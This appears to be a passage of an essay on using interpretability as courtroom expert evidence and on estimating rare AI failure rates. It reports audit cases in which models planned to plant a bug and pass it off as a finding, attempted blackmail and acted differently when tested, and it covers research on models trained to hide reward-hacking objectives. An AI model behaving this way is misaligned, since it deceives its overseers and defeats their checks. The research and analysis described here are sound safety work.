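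Anthropic has also applied the method to incidents from its safety audits. In a pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a bug in some software, decided to insert one and planned to present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared on the list as the model changed course, and "fake" appeared before it had written anything about deception. Another incident comes from the system card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. An auditor gave the model fabricated search results about Anthropic, and the model did not mention them in its reply. The list included "fake" and "injection", which suggests the model recognized a trick. These readings are more like a trace in a patient's blood than a rechallenge, because Gurnee and colleagues do not report changing the activations in either incident.

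An empty list would be weak evidence that nothing was wrong, because the method finds only single-token concepts and some behaviour does not depend on the concepts it finds. When the researchers swapped the concept "Spanish" for "French" while the model was reading a Spanish passage, the model named Victor Hugo as a famous author in the passage's language but still continued the passage in Spanish. They say the method might miss sufficiently practised misbehaviour in the same way.

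### Finding a hidden objective

Misbehaviour is harder to find when someone has deliberately hidden it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to believe that the systems scoring its answers during training have certain biases, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The model learned to exploit these biases and conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who did not know this then tried to discover what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to its internals and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model messages, failed.

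This is weaker evidence for interpretability than it may seem. The successful teams could also search the training data, so the result does not show how much they gained from looking inside the model. And even if access made no difference, if exactly one of the four teams failed, there was a 1 in 4 chance that it would be the one without access. Gurnee and colleagues later applied their own method to the same model. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared on the method's list even when they asked the model to multiply 17 by 23, but never for a version of the model without the hidden objective.

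In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test. They produced 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to Russia's interests, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only hold ordinary conversations. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which used another model to write many openings for the target model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. That tool did not examine the target model's internal workings.

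How much the internal tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. The tools helped most with models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confessing, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They lowered the rate by nearly four percentage points for models with stronger training against confessing. Steering models towards honesty cut the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models often confessed to misbehaviour they did not have, which wasted the agent's time.

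Internal tools have also had mixed results in other tests. *Pando* (2026) found that asking a model about its decisions works at least as well as any internal method tested, provided the model explains them faithfully. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an agent looked for biases that researchers had planted in clinical models. All three internal tools helped the agent find racial bias, but steering lowered its success at finding age bias by 0.21.

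### Ways an intervention can mislead

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching can change a model's output through a pathway that it does not normally use. Consider two of a model's activations. One is 1 when the text is about a cat and −1 when it is about a dog, but no later layer uses it. The other would make the model answer "cat" if it rose to 1, but in practice it is always 0. The pair is therefore (1, 0) for a cat and (−1, 0) for a dog. A researcher who suspects the direction v = (1, 1)/√2 copies the amount of v from the cat run into the dog run. The difference between the two amounts is √2, so the dog run becomes

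(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The other activation is now 1, and the model answers "cat". The researcher may conclude that the model uses v to identify the animal, but the model normally gets that information from somewhere else. An expert witness could make the same mistake after reproducing a harmful reply by changing something that had no part in producing the original.

Makelov and colleagues conclude only that researchers need further evidence before they trust a patching result. In this example, the researcher could patch the activations one at a time and see that neither changes the answer.

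Even when the intervention works as intended, more than one explanation may fit the results. For *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping them small enough to list every candidate explanation. In all cases, several explanations fitted equally well. Different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations.

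For a court, this matters only if the explanations differ on the question in dispute. If they all imply that the chatbot would not have given the advice without a certain feature, the expert does not have to choose between them. The objection is more serious when she predicts what the model would do in an untested conversation, because explanations that match on every tested case may differ on new ones.

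Ablation can also miss a real cause. After a person loses a kidney, the other one does more of the work, so normal blood tests do not show that the lost kidney was idle. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) reports that language models can compensate similarly when researchers ablate one of their layers. An ablation that leaves a model's behavior unchanged is therefore weaker evidence than one that changes it.

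Researchers can partly deal with this by holding other parts of the model fixed. Gurnee and colleagues split the pattern for each unspoken concept into a part their method can read and a remainder. Swapping only the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials. When they prevented later layers from passing the change on to the readable part, the figure fell to 6%, so most of the effect had come through the readable part.

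Sparse autoencoders have also disappointed some of the people who worked on them. In March 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported that a simple classifier trained directly on the activations detected harmful intent in users' messages better than one based on the autoencoder's features. The team reduced its work on the method, though Nanda now calls sparse autoencoders "useful and great but somewhat limited and flawed". A classifier needs examples of what it is supposed to detect, but an autoencoder can help researchers find something they weren't looking for, as it did at OpenAI. And if ablating a feature reliably changes the model's reply, that is evidence regardless of how the researcher found the feature, even if the autoencoder missed many others.

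### How a judge might apply Rule 702

No court appears to have ruled yet on whether a jury may hear this kind of evidence. Under Rule 702, the answer would depend largely on what the expert claimed.

Under *Daubert*, judges consider whether anyone has tested the method, and interpretability does well on this factor. Other researchers with access to a suitable model can repeat the experiments, and Nanda's group has reproduced Gurnee and colleagues' core results on an open-weight model, Qwen 3.6 27B. An expert who attributes a reply to a particular feature can usually test the claim by replaying the conversation. If she has the model but has not run this test, a judge would have good reason to exclude her testimony, as Selna excluded the untested theory about Toyota's throttle.

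The error rate is the weakest point. The 70% success rate for swaps measures how often an intervention works when researchers already know the intermediate step. It doesn't measure how often an expert names the right cause. *AuditBench* comes closer to measuring that, because researchers who plant a behaviour can count how often it is missed. Doctors cannot plant causes in patients to test differential etiology this way. In *AuditBench*, however, the agent made ten guesses per run and succeeded if any of them was right, while an expert witness normally has to settle on one. Sheshadri and colleagues add that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training.

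False alarms also matter. Suppose one model in 100 has a hidden objective, and a tool flags 90% of those models and 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 models, it flags 9 that have a hidden objective and 99 that do not, so a flagged model has only about an 8% chance of having one. Nanda expects many false positives from the method of Gurnee and colleagues and wants more data on how often they occur. He thinks the method is more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

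Researchers commonly use interventions to test causal claims about a model, but they disagree about how to find features and what their labels mean, so general acceptance is only partial. A judge could reasonably let an expert tell the jury that a harmful reply became less common when she removed a feature, but not that the model "wanted" to deceive the user. The 2023 amendment's limit on overstated opinions supports that distinction.

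The expert must also have applied the method reliably to the case. She should replay the plaintiff's conversation, compare the effect of her intervention with the effects of random changes of the same size, and report every feature she tried. Reporting them all matters because a search through many features will turn up some false causes by chance, as searches of drug-reaction databases do. Lindsey and colleagues partly guarded against this by labelling and grouping their features before they measured the effects of the interventions.

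A plaintiff may have trouble finding anyone who can do this work. Anthropic's researchers ran the experiments on Claude, and OpenAI's ran those on GPT-4o, because companies rarely give outsiders the weights of their commercial models. The plaintiff would need a court order for access, or would have to rely on tests the defendant chose to run. If the company has deleted the version the plaintiff used, neither side can run the experiment, and holding that deletion against the company is as fair as it would be if the company had deleted the chat logs.

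## Estimating the rate of a failure that has not been seen

A plaintiff needs to show only one path from the product to the harm. If her expert shows that a dangerous reply becomes much rarer when he removes a certain feature of the model, he doesn't need to have examined the other features. A developer that claims its model is safe has a harder task, because it must show that no path to serious harm is likely, including paths nobody has thought of.

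Suppose a model has 1,000 possible paths to some harm. A researcher examines each one and concludes that it is blocked, and each conclusion independently has a 99.9% chance of being right. The chance that all of them are right is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. A civil court requires a claim to be more likely than not, so a conclusion about a single path would easily meet that standard, but the claim that every path is blocked would not. The researcher would also need a complete list of paths, which current ways of tracing a model's computations cannot supply.

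Developers therefore rely heavily on testing, but it is hard to run enough tests to rule out rare failures. By the rule of three, if 100,000 test conversations produce no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a billion conversations would produce 30,000 failures. To lower the upper bound to one expected failure per billion conversations, the developer would need three billion failure-free tests, three times the number of conversations it is trying to predict. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while models in use handle billions a day.

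### Searching for the failure or extrapolating to it

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a version of this problem small enough to check the answers. Both worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI safety. They gave random strings of a particular kind, such as English words or fragments of computer code, to three small language models with one, two and four layers. The task was to estimate how often a model would choose a given token next. They picked tokens that the model chose between once in 100,000 and once in a billion strings, and found the true rates by running about 4.3 billion strings. They limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs.

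In one approach, importance sampling, researchers draw the inputs most likely to cause the failure more often than they occur naturally, then correct for this when counting failures. If an input x occurs naturally with probability p(x) and researchers draw it with probability q(x), a failure on x counts as p(x)/q(x) of a failure.

Suppose a model fails half the time when a prompt contains a certain word and never otherwise, and one prompt in a million contains the word. The true failure rate is 1 in 2 million. A researcher who puts the word in half of her prompts tests such prompts 500,000 times as often as they normally occur, so she counts each failure as 1/500,000 of a failure. In 1,000 prompts she sees about 250 failures, which count as 0.0005 of a failure. Dividing that by 1,000 prompts gives a rate of about 1 in 2 million.

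She has to know which inputs to favour. Wu and Hilton calculated how much each possible token change would raise the model's score for the target. One version of their method treated each position in the string separately, while another changed the string one token at a time and so could find tokens that mattered in combination.

The other approach, activation extrapolation, does not require an example of the failure. Suppose a model fails only when two parts of its activations are both extreme, and each is extreme in one run out of 10,000. In 65,536 runs, each part will be extreme six or seven times, but the two will probably never be extreme at once. A researcher can pair the first part from each run with the second part from every run, which gives 65,536², or about 4.3 billion, artificial cases. About 43 of them contain both extremes, a rate of 1 in 100 million. This estimate is correct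 if the two parts are independent, but too low if they tend to be extreme together.

Both versions of importance sampling beat this pairing method, and the one that handled combinations did better than the other on the larger models. A simpler extrapolation, which assumed a bell curve, was barely better than giving the same guess for every token.

Wu and Hilton nevertheless remained interested in extrapolation, because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure. That makes it a form of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. If a model misbehaves only when its input contains a password that nobody can guess, importance sampling finds no failures and the estimated rate is zero. A method that works from the model's activations might still detect the danger.

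Their ranking also depended on using the true rates to adjust each method's estimates, because some raw estimates were exactly zero and their scoring formula could not handle zeros. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know the true rates in practice. They use a score that allows estimates of zero and can penalize underestimates more than overestimates.

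They also tried a method that divides the path to the failure into stages. If one in ten of the cases that reach each stage gets through it, six stages are enough to estimate a probability of (1/10)^6, or one in a million, without a million samples. Their version moves through the model's activations instead of its text. It often did best when errors in either direction counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, the pairing method could do better because its estimates tend to be too high. A developer worried about a catastrophe might reasonably prefer that bias, since a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed catastrophe.

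The models in this newer study still had only one, two or four layers, and the failure was again a single token. Wu and Hilton admit that a developer could simply filter out one dangerous token. The failures people worry about usually take many steps, such as forming a plan and carrying it out.

### Calculating from the network's structure

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since turned to simpler networks, where it can study estimation mathematically. Its *Competing with sampling* illustrates how knowledge of structure could reduce the number of samples needed to estimate a rare event's probability. Suppose that a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of all three is 10^−18, so a tester would need about 10^18 samples to see one case. A researcher who knows the structure can estimate the three probabilities separately,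 with about three million samples in total, and multiply them.

The saving depends entirely on the three conditions being independent. If an unusual input that makes all three true at once turns up once in a billion conversations, the real probability is about a billion times higher than the estimate. Engineers made a similar mistake when they assumed that separately written versions of a program would fail independently.

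ARC conjectures that for any network, some method can use the network's structure to estimate its average output at least as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. The method may need an explanation of how the network works, but people would not have to understand that explanation, which could be as long as the network itself and written for another program to use.

The best results so far are for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes the distribution of inputs by its averages, variances and more detailed statistics, then calculates how each layer changes these, without running any inputs through the network. In a test on rare events in a network with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method used about as much computation as 5,695 samples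 would take. Its error was under 30% for events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000, and it outperformed the alternatives down to probabilities of nearly 1 in 57 million.

These impressive figures come from networks with random weights, which have not learned anything. Training creates dependencies between neurons that the calculation does not account for, and Wu and colleagues call trained networks a key challenge. Depth is also a problem, since the most detailed versions of the method did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers.

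The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to record a trained network's structure as training creates it. That structure may be too hard to recover from the finished network, since many cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no feasible examination reveals more than its inputs and outputs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that the organization does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind. If the estimate requires observing training, an outside expert who receives only the finished weights could not make it.

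ARC's executive director writes in *Returning to ARC* that anyone can find out how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain type of maths problem by running it, but nobody can yet predict the rate by analysing how the model works. The director estimates about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals in time, but considers them worth pursuing because success would greatly reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

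### Proofs that depend on an explanation

Another way to avoid sampling is to prove how well a model performs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tests whether interpretability can shorten such proofs, using one-layer models whose only task was to pick the largest of several numbers.

Suppose the model receives four numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64^4, or about 17 million, possible inputs, and the crudest proof runs the model on all of them. But if researchers know that the model puts more attention weight on larger numbers and then copies the number with the most weight, they can check the 4,096 pairs of numbers and the 64 possible copies, then calculate a limit on the error from everything else to get a guaranteed minimum accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how this also tests the researchers' explanation of the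 model, since a more accurate explanation gives a higher guaranteed minimum and a simpler one gives a shorter proof.

The main obstacle is that a proof has to assume the worst about every part the explanation leaves out, and in a deep network these worst cases accumulate until the guarantee is useless. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating what typically happens instead, which is close to ARC's approach but gives up the certainty that made a proof attractive.

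A proof about a chatbot would also need a mathematical definition of a harmful reply. Wu and Hilton suggest using a second model's classification as the definition. The proof would then show that the second model rarely classifies replies as harmful, which is weaker than showing that the replies are harmless.

### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

Jones and colleagues have tested a different method on commercial models. It uses statistics about a model's outputs, not its internal workings. They measure the probability that a prompt will produce a harmful reply, rather than only recording whether it did. A prompt that a model refuses 99 times out of 100 will usually look safe in a single test, even though the model answers it one time in 100.

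They then look at how the highest probability grows as they test more prompts. If p is the probability for the most dangerous prompt among n, they expect roughly

−ln p = C × n^(−k)

where they estimate the constants C and k from the ten most dangerous prompts in the test. In the following example, −ln p halves whenever the number of prompts grows tenfold:

| Number of prompts | −ln p | Probability of harm from the worst prompt |
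|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |

A developer who tested 1,000 prompts and found none that worked more than 2% of the time could predict that a much larger group of users would find one that worked more than a third of the time.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried this on Claude models with prompts asking how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the probability for the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the prompt-set sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. Such forecasts are useful for a rough warning, but if a forecast of 1% is within a factor of ten, the true probability could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. About a third of the forecasts were too low.

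Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because that takes little computation. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers generated many replies to each prompt and looked for a revealing keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, but going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at larger scales, but they could not check this. The method also assumes that danger rises smoothly from one prompt to the next. If a model fails only when given a secret password, its ten worst ordinary prompts would not reveal the failure.

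### Internal evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer might argue that its model cannot cause the harm, that outside safeguards would prevent it, or that the model would not attempt it. Evidence from inside the model is most useful for the last argument, because a model may behave well only when it recognizes a test. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail only after researchers suppressed its test-related activations. A safety case based only on its normal behaviour in that test would have overstated its safety.

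ARC's proposal would rely mainly on internal evidence. Researchers would use what they learned about a model's structure to estimate its probability of causing a catastrophe, then train the model until the estimate was acceptably low. This training may lower the estimate without lowering the risk. ARC recognizes this danger and wants an estimator that stays accurate even when the model has been trained against it, but nobody has built one.

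A more modest safety case would treat an internal examination as one test among several. Suppose that a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a hidden objective, and that a tool flags 90% of such models and 10% of the others. If the tool does not flag this model, the probability falls to

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 1.2%

A second tool with the same accuracy and independent errors would reduce the chance from 1.2% to about 0.14%. But two tools that read the same activations may well miss the same things, in which case the second adds little. A 1.2% chance might be acceptable for a model that drafts emails but not for one that could help someone build a biological weapon.

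### How reliable interpretability could become

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, hoped for something like a very accurate MRI scan of a model. He wrote that developers learn of a jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into breaking its rules, only by finding one that works. If they could look inside the model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically. He also argued that companies avoid using AI where a few mistakes could be very harmful, because they cannot set firm limits on its behaviour. According to Ben's Bites' *Anthropic CEO wants to open the black box of AI models*, he wanted Anthropic to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

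Detecting most problems would be a great achievement and would help a plaintiff's expert a good deal, but it would not be enough to support a claim of safety. If a model has five serious problems and a tool finds each with a probability of 90%, there is a 41% chance that it misses at least one. The comparison with MRI also leaves out that the miss rate is harder to measure for AI models. Doctors know how often scans miss tumours because they can compare the scans with what surgeons later find. Researchers can make this comparison for AI models mainly with problems they planted themselves.

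Less than two weeks later, Nanda argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that current research would not produce highly reliable ways to judge whether a superintelligent system is safe. Interpretability tools make errors, researchers seldom have known answers to check the results against, and failing to find deception does not prove that there is none. He was just as doubtful about behavioural tests, which a clever enough system could recognise as tests. He concluded that developers should use interpretability as one of several layers of defence.

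Nanda's argument is persuasive if interpretability means people looking for suspicious features. It is less decisive against ARC's plan to calculate a probability from the whole network, but that plan has not yet worked on a trained language model. Nanda and Amodei disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest, because a tool can find most problems without being able to certify that none remain.

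By December 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had changed its work accordingly. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he wrote that the team had given up trying to understand models completely and was instead working on tasks where it could measure whether its methods helped. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the podcast 80,000 Hours, summarised his view as being that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". But Nanda told the podcast that he had become a convert to probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, covers the risks of powerful AI more broadly.

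### When the users, the tools or the model change

Every estimate of a failure rate assumes a particular mix of inputs. Suppose a model fails in 1 in 10 million ordinary conversations and in 1 in 1,000 conversations of some unusual kind, which make up 1 in 100,000 of the total. The overall failure rate is about 1.1 in 10 million. If a new group of users raises the unusual share to 1 in 100, the same model fails in about 1 in 100,000 conversations, some 90 times as often.

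People who want the model to fail make its failure rate harder to estimate. A jailbreak may be so odd that no ordinary user would type it, but once someone posts it online, thousands can copy it. ARC argues that researchers can safely learn about inputs from samples, because nature has not been optimized to fool them, as a model might have been. That is reasonable for homework questions but not for prompts from users trying to defeat the safeguards. Jones and colleagues say they did not test how a different kind of prompt would affect their forecasts.

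Giving an AI system new tools changes the harm a failure can cause. If a chatbot writes a command that would break into a computer, nothing happens unless someone runs it, but an agent can run it immediately. Agents can also influence one another, as OpenAI's did before they attacked Hugging Face, so a group of agents can't be treated as many independent trials. Applying the rule of three or the forecasts from sampled prompts to such groups would require separate evidence about them.

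A new version of a model may need a new estimate even if it passes all the old tests. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, explain that two networks can perform equally well on their training data but compute their answers in different ways, and so behave differently on new inputs. Further training on a narrow task can also change a model's behavior well beyond that task, as it did in GPT-4o. If researchers know which internal process kept the old version safe, they can at least check whether the new one still uses it.

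Developers can also keep estimating the failure rate after release. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the most dangerous prompts real users send and updating the forecast as they arrive, which would reduce the problem of unrepresentative tests. This works best for harms that build up gradually, because the developer can withdraw the model when the forecast worsens. If the first failure would be a catastrophe, the developer needs a good estimate before release.
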